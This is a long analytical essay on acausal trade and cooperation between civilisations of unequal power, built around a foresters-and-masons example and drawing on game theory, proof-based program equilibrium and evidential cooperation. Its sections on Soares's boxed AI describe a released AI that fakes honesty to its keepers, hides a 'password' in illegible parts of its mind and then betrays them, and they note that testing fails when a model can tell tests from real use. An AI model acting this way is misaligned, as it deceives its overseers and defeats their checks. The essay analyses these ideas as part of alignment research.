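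Once released, the AI can keep the bargain or turn everything into paperclips. Its choice depends on whether its keepers would have left it in the box if it had been going to betray them. They had looked over its design, understood some of it, and put the chance that it was honest at 50%. That gave them an expected quarter of the universe, which was more than they hoped to get from the next AI. But a dishonest AI would have looked the same to them, so they would have released it too. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying them, and it gets twice as many paperclips.

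The AI's decision depends on whether its keepers would have treated this particular AI differently if it had been a traitor. They could be right that half of the AIs they might have built are honest, and even be fairly good at telling kind AIs from unkind ones in general, and still treat this one the same either way.

Let *a* be the chance that the keepers release an honest AI, and *b* the chance that they release a traitor. An AI that hands over a share *s* of the universe keeps 1 − *s*, and it hands over nothing unless they release it. Honesty is better for it when *a*(1 − *s*) > *b*, which means that the most it would hand over is

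*s* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*.

To get half the universe, the keepers must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a traitor. If they would release 90% of honest AIs and 60% of traitors, they could get at most a third. If they are only guessing, they are equally likely to release either and get nothing.

This step of Soares's argument is sound, and it also applies when the two sides have no contact. Suppose the masons plant forests because they think there is a 50% chance that the foresters are honest. The masons are then in the same position as the keepers, unless their estimate would have been lower if the foresters had been going to cheat.

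The keepers need the AI to be legible. Legibility is how well one party can predict what another will do by examining its reasoning. If the keepers would release only a mind they could read, the AI would have a reason to make itself readable. Soares accepts this, but he thinks the AI would have an even stronger reason to fake readability, and that letting it argue for its own honesty would give it more chances to deceive. If an AI's workings are mostly obscure, a treacherous AI could make any argument that an honest one could.

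He adds that if people could check that an AI would keep a complicated bargain, they could more easily check that it was unconditionally kind, so they could build a kind AI and would not need to bargain. This is a good reason for people not to rely on bargaining with an AI they build themselves. It doesn't apply to the foresters and masons, because neither can choose what the other is like.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a theorem that supports Soares on traitors. In their model, two players submit computer programs that play a game for them, and each program receives only partial information about the other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. In any equilibrium where neither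 player randomises and neither can gain by changing its program alone, a player with undetectable deviations takes the action that is best for it given what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that action is to defect, and the other player then does better to defect as well, so one such player is enough to end cooperation.

The theorem also shows the limits of testing, which works only if the stronger party can't tell a test from the real thing. If it can, and the weaker party sees only its behaviour in certain tests, the stronger party can behave well in those and differently everywhere else.

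But the theorem relies on a test of equilibrium that a logical decision theorist might reject. Under this test, two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing its own program while the other's stayed the same. A player who thinks that both programs were chosen by the same reasoning would not expect the other's to stay the same. The theorem therefore leaves open whether similar reasoners could trade without being able to inspect each other.

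### The hidden password

Soares thinks an AI could cheat weak partners, such as its keepers, and still trade with strong ones, even though the strong ones could see that it cheats. It would add a few parts to its mind that its keepers can't follow, and hide a password in them. It would then cooperate with anyone who understands its mind well enough to find the password. In his example, a more capable alien examines the mind, finds the password "potato" and says it, and the AI cooperates. The keepers see a mind that is mostly clear, with a few parts they can't follow, so they decide that it is probably honest and release it, and the AI then cheats them.

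The keepers could protect themselves by refusing to release any mind with a part they didn't understand. Soares agrees that he would release only a mind he understood in depth. But he expects that people would rarely understand one that well, and that somebody else would release another AI while they waited.

He also considers whether the password would put off other trading partners. Some might refuse on principle to deal with a mind that cheats the weak. Soares replies that they would have to offer the AI more than half of the universe it could reach, since that is what it gains by cheating, and he doubts they have that much. Others might be just capable enough to understand the AI without the extra parts but not with them. A mind that is harder to understand can cheat more weak partners but loses some that it would have liked to trade with, and Soares says he doesn't know which effect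 matters more.

The trick works only on somebody who examines the mind, and the masons will never see how the foresters reason. But the foresters can have the same policy without a password. They can decide to keep their side of the trade only with civilisations that are able to predict them, and the masons might guess that an advanced civilisation would do this. So the masons can't take the foresters' honesty towards their equals as evidence that the foresters will be honest with them. However, if some civilisations as weak as the masons really would plant forests only for an honest partner, the foresters lose those forests by following this policy.

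### Confidence to within 10⁻²⁴

People might hope for far less than half the universe, such as a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources the AI could reach. By the formula above, the AI should give its keepers a star system if (*a* − *b*)/*a* is greater than 10⁻²⁴. A smaller value would mean near certainty that the keepers' decision had nothing to do with the AI's honesty, and it seems incredible that anyone could be so sure.

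Soares thinks a superintelligence could put the chance that its keepers had read its mind correctly as low as 10⁻²⁴. He says this would take about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, though the exact figure is just under 80. With a star system at stake, the AI could use a star's worth of resources to study how people think. It could scan the keepers' brains, check the record of what they examined, and find that they never looked at the part of its mind that mattered, or that they missed the password. Soares grants that people have a much better chance than 10⁻²⁴ of looking in the right place. But he argues that success and failure both leave traces, so an AI whose keepers had failed could usually become almost certain of it.

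The arithmetic is right, but eighty coin tosses count as so much evidence only because they are independent. More evidence does not reduce the chance of a mistake that affects all of it. The AI might have the wrong theory of what it means for one choice to depend on another, a question that Yudkowsky and Soares left open. If the AI gave a one-in-a-billion chance to a theory on which the keepers' choice did depend on its own, that chance would be far greater than 10⁻²⁴. But it would also have to consider equally strange theories on which honesty made its release less likely, and the two kinds of theory might cancel out. Soares could also reply that a superintelligence would have settled such questions. His claim could be true, but it requires the AI to be right about decision theory as well as about what its keepers did.

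The argument changes in two ways when the civilisations are out of contact. First, the foresters have no brain scans or records, because nothing from the masons' region reaches them. They can only estimate what civilisations like the masons can usually do, and that could hardly give them a confidence of 10⁻²⁴ about strangers.

Second, they don't need to. The figure is so small because the AI gains almost everything in return for almost nothing, and the masons can't offer terms like that. The foresters should refuse an equal exchange of planets if dependence is below 0.1, and should refuse even the most generous terms the masons could accept if it is below 0.01. So the foresters would need to be only about 99% sure that the masons couldn't tell an honest partner from a cheat, and someone a million years ahead might quite easily be that sure.

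The masons' best hope is that they need to predict only whether the foresters build monuments for civilisations like them. People can often predict the result of a process they couldn't carry out themselves. Someone who can't follow a chess champion's reasoning can still be fairly sure that she will beat a beginner. But the easiest thing to predict about a very capable agent is that it will get what it wants, so if the foresters would get more forests by cheating, the masons should expect them to cheat.

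### When the stronger party predicts too well

Sometimes the weaker party predicts correctly and both sides still lose. This happens in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher devised and Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011. The predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't simulate her, but it knows which decision theory she follows and how much she can compute, and it reasons from that. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

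She simulates the predictor and learns whether it has put the million dollars in the opaque box. She now treats the answer as a mathematical fact, with the same probability whatever she does. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in either case, so she takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning in outline, so it leaves the opaque box empty. She correctly learns from her simulation that the box is empty, and she gets $1,000. An agent who couldn't simulate the predictor, and who took only the opaque box on general grounds, would have got $1,000,000.

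The same thing could happen to the foresters. Suppose they can compute exactly what the masons will conclude. Whatever that is, the foresters get 50 more forests by keeping their planets than by honouring the trade, so they keep them. The masons realise this, so they don't plant, and each side ends up with 100 of what it wants instead of 550. The trade fails even though the masons predicted the foresters correctly, because the foresters treat the masons' prediction as settled.

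One remedy is for the stronger party to decide before it runs the simulation. It could look for a short argument in favour of cooperating and act on that. A weaker predictor could follow such an argument, though not a decision that rests on a huge simulation. Drescher aimed his example at updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to ignore what she has learned about her own situation. That instruction doesn't solve the problem, because the agent works out the predictor's guess instead of observing it, and working things out is part of how she chooses a policy.

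Attempts to model the problem formally have had mixed results. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* looks at cases where one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The agent takes one box in one case and both in the other. When it takes both, its formal system proves that taking one box would bring it $0, and doesn't prove that it would bring $1,000,000. That looks more like a flaw in how the agent reasons about its options than a good reason for taking both, although one could argue that taking both is right because the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent.

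A stronger party that wants the weaker party's forests therefore has to keep its decision simple and ignore what it could easily calculate, and the weaker party has to believe that it will do so. Soares's released AI faces the same temptation to calculate, but more strongly, because it already has what it wanted.

### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists have worked out what happens when both sides can inspect each other fully. In their model, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by replacing only its own.

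The oldest cooperative example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else, because the other player's copy would then defect. But the arrangement is very fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect, as Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

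A program would do better to respond to what its opponent will do than to how the opponent's code is written. It could simulate its opponent, but if the opponent simulates it in return, neither finishes. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proofs instead of simulation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Critch's FairBots, from the first section, work this way. Each defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

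Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can also prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates and so would cooperate too, making *P* true. The system can carry out this argument because it uses only the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem the system can prove *P*. Both FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate. A program that defects can't exploit them, because no sound system can prove that such a program will cooperate.

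Real programs can't search for proofs for ever. Critch's version of the theorem covers programs that search only proofs up to a certain length, and shows that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this result by computer.

Payor's lemma leads to cooperation by a shorter route, which Critch recommends in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) as an alternative to nested simulations. Let *x* be "both parties cooperate", and let □ mean "it is provable that". Each party cooperates if it can prove that *x* is true if *x* is provable. The reasoning takes six lines:

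1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). This follows because line 1 is provable.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is what the two parties' rules amount to.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). The first four lines are a proof of line 4.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

This can work between sides of unequal ability, but only if each can reason about the other's actual program. A proof that both cooperate has to describe both programs and fit within the smaller of their two limits. A FairBot that can handle a million symbols can prove nothing about an opponent that takes a billion symbols to describe. The foresters could get round this by handing the decision to a short program, but the masons would need to know that the program was really in charge. The keepers had the same difficulty with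 the AI's hidden parts.

Proof-based programs also differ in how they treat Soares's rock. A FairBot can easily prove that the rock will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Bárász and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The rock wouldn't, so PrudentBot exploits it. To run this check on a FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that the FairBot's search for a proof would fail. It can't do so with the axioms the FairBot uses, so Bárász and colleagues gave it stronger ones. If both programs have limited budgets, according to Duclaux and colleagues, the only substitute for stronger axioms is a larger budget, and whether an equal budget would be enough is an open question. Telling a fair partner from an unconditional cooperator may therefore take more reasoning power than the partner has. If so, a stronger civilisation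 can identify the unconditional cooperators among weaker ones, but a weaker civilisation can't tell whether a stronger one is an unconditional cooperator.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much information the programs need about each other to cooperate. They ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs that received only partial information about their opponents, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Some programs cooperated if they assigned at least a 50% probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Full cooperation became stable for these programs once transparency reached 0.14 for information about behaviour, or 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required a probability of 80% needed a transparency of 0.48 for behaviour, and those that required certainty needed complete transparency.

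This result is encouraging for a party that can't read its opponent well, but the experiment doesn't test Soares's argument. Both players received equally good information and knew which eight programs were possible, and none of the eight was built to look honest to a weak opponent and cheat it.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubts that proofs are the right model of acausal trade. Searching for proofs takes far too long in practice, and nobody knows how to extend these results much beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expects that some other mathematical justification for such cooperation exists.

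### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a more unequal case. One player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do, and the other can't simulate back.

One-sided prediction can help both sides, as in a loan. The lender gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 1 if he defaults. The borrower gains 1 if he repays and 2 if he defaults. Without simulation the borrower would default, so the lender refuses and both get nothing. Suppose the lender can simulate the borrower, which lowers her payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, she simulates him half the time, lending only if he would repay, and lends without checking the other half. He plans to default one time in ten. She averages 0.8 and he averages 1, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Kovařík and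 colleagues find that simulation can benefit both players in this way when it lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly and the only obstacle is that the simulator can't trust the other player.

In some other games, only the simulator benefits. In one that Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game, free simulation creates a second equilibrium that leaves the simulator worse off. Being predictable can be an advantage, because a player who is sure that the other will simulate it can in effect move first. In another game, the players collaborate as long as one of them doesn't try to guess the other's password. Simulation that took few resources would spoil this, so both would rather it took too many to be worth using. In some games where both players can walk away, either can profit only if simulation takes some resources, but not prohibitively many.

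The loan was possible because the lender, who had to trust the borrower, could also simulate the borrower. In Soares's example, the keepers have to trust the AI but can't simulate it. If the AI had to do its part first and rely on the keepers to honour the bargain later, its ability to predict them would help both sides. When the foresters and masons trade out of contact, each has to trust the other, so the foresters' ability to simulate the masons solves only half of the problem. The foresters also have no access to the real masons, so they can simulate only their best guess at what the masons are like.

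### Trading with equals through fiction

If unequal ability is the obstacle, people might do better to look for partners at their own level, as Christopher King proposes in *Acausal Now*. He accepts that people probably can't bargain acausally with superintelligences but thinks they could with aliens of similar technology, at least for practice.

King begins with aliens whom people expect to meet one day. His example uses impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a good deed. If people suspect the aliens like giant cubes, they can build some now and sell the certificates to investors, who hope to resell them to the aliens eventually. The price would reflect the chance that the aliens exist and like cubes. This trade requires skill at forecasting, but it isn't acausal, because the aliens pay after contact.

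For aliens people will never meet, King replaces simulation with fiction. An author on Earth writes about aliens who have their own story about Earth, which happens to be accurate. Human fans want the aliens to hold a space battle as a sport, and the alien fans want giant cubes on Earth. The human fans offer a certificate for a cube, the offer appears in the aliens' story, and the aliens hold their battle and accept. Both authors record the exchange in a ledger. To help match stories with each other, King imagines a market containing every story that describes the market correctly. He then gives Olivia, a sales agent there, half of the certificate for his own essay in return for half of her commissions.

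A commenter objected that King could cancel the deal at any time and Olivia could do nothing about it, because she is only as clever as he writes her. King is to Olivia as a superintelligence is to people. Her choice doesn't depend on accurately predicting his, so if he keeps his promise, it is because he wants to keep promises or is enjoying himself.

King answered that all acausal trade is like this. Anybody can "predict" that the other side will do wonderful things for no reason, and someone satisfied with that doesn't need to trade. Bargains hold because the parties keep their word and can predict each other's honesty. He admitted he had made the deal with Olivia mostly because it was funny, but said he would keep it.

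The commenter is right about Olivia. King decides what she will do, so she can't respond to anything he hasn't already chosen. King's answer shows that a genuine trade would need a real partner whose decision depends on his honesty, and writing a story doesn't produce one. An author could use fiction to think carefully about what distant aliens might want, much as the foresters think about the masons. But to trade with them, he would need some reason to believe that, of all the aliens he could describe, his were close to the real ones, and that the real ones had described him.

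Equal ability doesn't solve this either. It removes the dangers of dealing with a stronger party, since neither side can hide a password from the other or calculate the other's guess in advance. But if two civilisations are equally poor at predicting each other and can only guess, their choices depend on each other no more than those of the keepers and the AI do. King planned to write next about beings in this universe whom light from Earth will never reach. The commenter could imagine trading with some of them, if they were humans who had travelled beyond that limit, because a shared heritage would give each side grounds to think that the other reasons as it does.

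## Cooperation that rests on similar reasoning instead of prediction

An agent may be able to learn about others from her own choice, without modelling any of them. If a thousand strangers reason as she does, her decision to cooperate is evidence that many of them will cooperate too. This link between choices could matter a great deal to the weaker party, which is bad at prediction.

Hofstadter's superrationality bases cooperation on similar reasoning instead of prediction. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) adapts one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people get the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C gives each of the others $2, and answering D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. Each gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. But a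 player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C, whatever the other nineteen do.

A superrational player also considers what she can infer about the others from her own answer. If the probability that each of them answers C is higher by *d* when she does, she should answer C when 19 × $2 × *d* > $5, so *d* has to exceed about 0.13. The more players there are, the smaller *d* can be. With two players, no value of *d* would be high enough, but with 201, just over 0.0125 would be enough.

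In the version closer to Hofstadter's own, the letter tells the players that they are all highly rational. In another version, it tells them that they think alike about strange problems. If one civilisation is a million years ahead of the other, the gap doesn't affect the link between their decisions as long as the problem has one correct answer that both can find. But it may destroy a link that depends on shared habits of thought.

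### Helping partners one cannot identify

Oesterheld thinks superrationality has little use on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. A universe with a vast number of civilisations is different, because nobody can observe the distant ones. Cooperation of this kind between distant civilisations is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, after evidential decision theory.

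In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 to her, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with broader values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art has already filled her own world with art and could easily relieve a lot of suffering there. If the two think alike, each has reason to help the other's cause. Oesterheld's rule of thumb is to help others achieve their goals whenever they would gain much more than the helper gives up.

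A partner is an agent who accepts this reasoning and whose choices depend on one's own. As in any acausal trade, it must also care about what happens in other regions and want something different from what one wants oneself, or there is nothing to exchange. Ideally, all partners would act on the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Treutlein proves in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that they must do this to reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A civilisation that knows too little to help much now can still prepare to help later. Oesterheld recommends making sure that our descendants cooperate in this way, since they will be better at working out what distant partners want.

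A civilisation can benefit from cooperating even if the one it helps cannot repay it. Suppose a third civilisation, the anglers, wants lakes, and each civilisation's planets are ten times better suited to what another wants than to what its owners want: the foresters' planets to monuments, the masons' to lakes and the anglers' to forests. The foresters give up 50 forests to build monuments, and the masons cannot repay them. But the foresters get 500 forests if the anglers follow the same rule. They should therefore build the monuments if doing so raises the probability that the anglers plant forests by more than 10 percentage points, even if it is no evidence of what the masons will do. Oesterheld concludes that one should help cooperators who cannot help in return, because one's choice may be linked to the choices of others who can.

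The first premise of the ant objection, that the weaker party has nothing the stronger needs, is therefore not enough to rule out help, because the weaker party may have something a third party needs. But this argument doesn't cover a party with nothing to offer anyone. The foresters could follow a rule of helping only those who can contribute somewhere in the circle, and expect the anglers to follow the same rule. They would get just as many forests without spending planets on anyone who contributes nothing. Ants also don't follow any such rule, which is another reason they would be left out.

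The links between choices may also run in only one direction. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a list of objections and answers, considers a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. It tentatively advises Alice to help Charlie. Charlie has a reason to cooperate because his cooperation is evidence that Alice will help him, while Alice gets help from Bob. Similarly, the masons' choice might be evidence about the foresters' choice, but not the reverse. The foresters may still have a reason to help the masons if the foresters' choice is evidence about the choice of someone else who can help them.

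### Two groups of unequal size and wealth

Each player in the letter game is the only one who cares about her bank balance, but a civilisation in a large universe probably shares its values with others. If a forester civilisation decides to give planets away, that is evidence that other forester civilisations will too, and every planet they give away means fewer of the forests it values.

Suppose there are 1,000 forester civilisations with 100 planets each, and 5,000 mason civilisations with four planets each. A forester planet can still hold one forest or ten monuments, and a mason planet ten forests or one monument. Under the proposed deal, each forester civilisation builds monuments on 20 of its planets, and each mason civilisation plants forests on two. If everyone took part, the foresters would give up 20,000 forests and gain 100,000 forests, and the masons would give up 10,000 monuments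 and gain 200,000 monuments.

Each civilisation decides alone. Suppose its cooperation makes every other member of its own group 20% more likely to cooperate. A forester civilisation that cooperates then expects a loss of about 4,000 forests, only 20 of them its own. Its gain depends on how much its cooperation raises the chance that the masons cooperate. The table shows the net result, to the nearest thousand, for different levels of dependence between the groups. The last column assumes each forester civilisation gives 10 planets instead of 20.

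| Dependence across the groups | Foresters' gain in forests | Masons' gain in monuments | Either side's gain if foresters give 10 planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 16,000 | 38,000 | 18,000 |
| **0.10** | 6,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| **0.04** | 0 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| **0.03** | −1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| **0.02** | −2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| **0.01** | −3,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The foresters lose interest in the original deal once dependence across the groups falls to 0.04, while the masons would still gain a lot. The masons can keep the foresters in the deal by accepting half as many monuments, but at 0.02 this stops working too, and no other rate would suit both sides. This limit is a tenth of the dependence within each group, because each planet does ten times as much for the other side as for its owner. If dependence within the groups were 0.9, dependence across them would have to exceed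 0.09 for a deal to suit both sides.

Finnveden derives the general condition in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023). It uses a ratio for each group, which is the group's dependence on the other group divided by its dependence on its own members. In this example, the product of the two ratios has to exceed 1/100. The earlier condition for a single pair of civilisations was the same, but used the dependence itself instead of these ratios.

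A large universe can make a trade possible that wouldn't work between two agents alone. In Finnveden's example, Alice values only paperclips but can make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip. Bob values only staples and needs the same resources to make either. If each one's cooperation makes the other's only 10% more likely, no deal works, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 1. Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents like each of them, and an agent's cooperation makes cooperation 20% more likely within its own group and 10% more likely in the other group. The ratio of the second effect to the first is one half for both groups, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

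This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents in each group. If one group is small, each of its members can give more, or each member of the other group can give less. So the masons' poverty and numbers limit how much they can trade, but don't determine whether they can trade at all. But Finnveden assumes that everyone agrees on the numbers. In practice, each side might take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common, which could prevent a deal.

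Treutlein shows how much such disagreement could matter. In his model, the gains from trade depend on how likely each kind of agent thinks it is that any other agent is of the other kind. Someone certain that everyone is like her has nobody to trade with. When both sides start with equal resources and value grows with the square root of what they spend, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of this probability, so halving the probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

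Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred's introduction to the subject, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), describes a million agents who can each either take $1 for their own values or divide $3 equally among everybody's. Ten thousand of them share your values. Your choosing an option raises the probability that another agent chooses it by 0.002 if that agent shares your values, and by 0.001 otherwise. Taking the dollar increases the money going to your values by about $21, and sharing increases it by about $30. With these numbers, sharing would stop being better if your influence on the other agents fell below about a third of your influence on those who share your values.

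Nguyen and Aldred also note that the partners with the most to give may be the hardest to influence. A superintelligence with alien values could do far more for us than humans in another branch could, but our choices may give us almost no evidence about what it will do. Near-copies of us in another branch would probably choose as we do, but they have less power and would mostly be doing what we want anyway.

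### Whether a gap in technology breaks the link

There is a good case that a large technological gap leaves very little correlation between the two groups' choices. A forester civilisation knows that it is rich and a million years ahead, and is deciding whether to give up a fifth of its planets to people who could never threaten it. A mason civilisation is deciding whether to give up half of everything it has, in the hope that someone vastly more capable is doing something similar. Foresters all face the same choice, so they are likely to choose alike, but it's much less clear why the masons' choice should vary with theirs.

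The foresters may also know too much to cooperate on this basis. Under evidential decision theory, an agent's choice can count as evidence about what others will do only if the agent doesn't already know. According to the list of objections and answers, a distant superintelligence might already know everything people will do, in which case its own choice would give it no evidence about theirs. Oesterheld titles two parts of his discussion "Lack of knowledge is evidential power".

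Knowing oneself well could have the same effect. Defenders of evidential decision theory often say that the smoker in the smoking lesion problem can feel her desire to smoke before she decides. That desire is already evidence that she may have the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence. Similarly, a civilisation that fully understood its own reasoning could see which considerations were moving it and infer what similar minds elsewhere would do before it acted. The masons, who understand themselves less well, might still learn something from their own choice. But a trade between just these two groups still needs some dependence on both sides.

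The opposite case relies on the fact that a choice can be described more or less generally. Only the foresters can decide to "build monuments on 20 planets", but both sides can decide to "help others when it takes few resources, if they would do the same". Finnveden suggests that an agent could choose a method of deciding. It would look for a joint plan for everybody that shares the gains fairly and makes each party expect to do better by following the method than by pursuing only its own goals. Then it would do its part. The choice to use this method doesn't depend on how rich or knowledgeable the agent is, so very different agents could face the same choice.

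He gives a small example with unequal options. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Each thinks that using the method makes the other 50% more likely to use it. Under the method, Bob might send $2.33, because then both expect to gain about 17 cents. Neither has to find an action that resembles the other's, since both are asking what a fair plan would require of them.

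A technological gap could even strengthen the link on one side. Someone who reasons evidentially may think that few people do but that many advanced AIs will, which would make her choice better evidence about the average AI than about the average person. But the AIs' choices would be weaker evidence about people, most of whom don't reason as they do, than about other AIs. Finnveden expects the second effect at least to cancel the first, so that the product of the two sides' ratios of evidence about the other side to evidence about their own stays below one in any reasonable situation, though he hasn't proved it. That leaves plenty of room for trade when each planet does ten times as much for the other side.

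A civilisation that chooses a general policy still has to carry it out later. A commenter on the list of objections pointed out that sincerely intending to help is different from making one's future self help. When the time comes, the foresters have to decide whether to build these monuments on these planets. The agents whose choices vary with that decision are those in the same concrete position, mostly other foresters. The masons' choices were linked to the foresters' choice of a general policy, which has already been made. Treutlein avoids this difficulty by assuming that agents can commit themselves to a compromise. This may be easier for an advanced civilisation, which could build machines to carry out its policy. If a civilisation can't do anything like this, the general argument gives it little reason to help.

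Cooperation based on similarity may also require more prediction from the weaker party than it seems to. Treutlein thinks that people might be able to cooperate this way, but that trade through mutual simulation is probably possible only for superhuman AI. Yet he sees no difference in principle between the two. To learn anything from her own choice, an agent has to work out what a mind similar but not identical to hers would do in a similar but not identical position, while that mind is trying to work out the same about her. The masons have to do some of this reasoning about the foresters, even if they only want to know how the foresters choose a general policy.

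Strong parties may also cooperate with each other at the weak party's expense. Finnveden describes a game in which two players can each press a button that takes $1 from themselves and $1 from a third player and gives the other $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can join in by giving up another $1 so that the first two get $1 more each, but the three players' combined gain is then only $3. The first two can get $4 without the third player, so $3 isn't enough to match that and leave the third player no worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Finnveden admits that his method gives the wrong answer here, because it predicts a deal that benefits all three. If the first two players are advanced civilisations and the third is a primitive one, the advanced civilisations gain from reasoning similarly to each other, at the primitive one's expense.

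### Guesswork about who reasons alike

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler attacks the assumption that agents with different values are linked at all. He wrote the essay in 2023 and posted it later with a warning that he no longer agreed with all of it. He says that following the same kind of decision theory isn't enough to link two agents. They must also have seen compatible evidence and draw similar conclusions from it. People are so erratic that one person might reach different conclusions on different days, depending on her mood or who was talking to her.

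Buhler then argues that Alice before lunch is more likely to choose as Alice does after lunch than a random cooperator from another part of the universe is, because the two Alices share a history. Similarly, he says, two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a recent common ancestor. A common origin also shapes what agents want, so most agents whose choices depend on Alice's will already share her values, and she gains nothing by trading with them.

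DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, makes a related case using a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He aims the argument mainly at humans and early AIs, but thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. In the example of the foresters and masons, dependence would be high within each group and low between the groups, so the trade would end.

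Buhler's point about fragility is a weaker objection than his point about origins. For simplicity, he treats two agents as either linked or not. But if a change of mood can break links, they will be weak among the foresters too, and a forester civilisation that cooperates will expect fewer other foresters to follow it. Finnveden observes, as do Nguyen and Aldred, that halving every link in a large enough population leaves the decision unchanged, because only the ratio between link strengths matters. A common origin does affect that ratio, so anyone who thinks the foresters and masons can trade has to explain why they would reason alike without one.

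The usual explanation for similar reasoning is convergence. Nguyen and Aldred expect successful agents to end up reasoning in similarly effective ways, whatever they value. Civilisations with no common history would presumably agree about addition, and might come to agree about how to cooperate. But human experts still disagree about Newcomb's problem despite their common history. Convergence could also favour stronger civilisations, because if civilisations come to agree as they advance, the foresters will agree with others at their level long before the masons catch up. The foresters' choice would then be better evidence about other advanced civilisations than about the masons.

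Another reply is that there are so many civilisations that, even if any particular one is very unlikely to be linked to us, we can be confident that some are. Oesterheld compares them to a million balls in a box, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Many of the balls are almost certainly blue. This answers the objection that such cooperation is a bet on a tiny chance, but it doesn't show that the links across groups are strong enough compared with those within them. The chances also have to be independent, as with the coin tosses in Soares's argument. It may be that either all pairs of minds a million years apart can be linked or none can, in which case adding more pairs doesn't help.

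Nobody has a way to measure these links. Nguyen and Aldred take no position on the range of plausible ratios, though Nguyen personally thinks the true one is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Oesterheld has guessed that cooperating is worth as much to his values as having between 1.5 and 5 times the resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that produced some of this work, says in its *Overview* that the subject is not one of its current priorities. Buhler concludes that people who can't tell what their partners value should act as they would have anyway. That advice is reasonable for people now but weaker for a civilisation a million years ahead, which could study what kinds of minds evolve and what they tend to want.

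But such a civilisation is also the most likely to lose its links by learning too much. If the foresters are out of contact with the masons, they can at least never observe what the masons decide. They also can't be certain of their own choice while they are still making it. A comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that learning a lot about a partner helps in ordinary acausal trade but may hurt in this kind of cooperation, perhaps because the two involve learning different things. That seems right. The foresters can tell whether the two sides think alike if they learn how the masons reason. But if they work out what the masons will decide, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, unless they stick to the policy they would have chosen before they knew.

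## What the weaker side can pay, and on what terms

Even if the masons' choice does depend on the foresters', the foresters have no reason to build monuments unless they get something in return. The masons don't need to be rich or clever, but they must offer something the foresters value more than what they give up for it.

A weaker civilisation can most easily offer whatever takes few resources in its own region, as forests do on the masons' wet planets. It doesn't need advanced technology to have such an advantage. Its region may have a lot of empty space or dense sources of energy, or it may have quarrelsome neighbours and be well placed to keep the peace among them.

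The foresters may also want something that can exist only in the masons' region. For example, they might want every inhabited region to keep some of its original wildlife, or want less suffering everywhere. Planting more forests at home wouldn't achieve either in the masons' region, however rich the foresters are. The masons might do so by leaving a valley alone or giving up a cruel practice. *Universes can specialize*, an essay from around the end of 2025, mentions people who want one small structure in as many universes as possible. It suggests that universes that aren't especially good at producing anything may mostly serve wishes like these.

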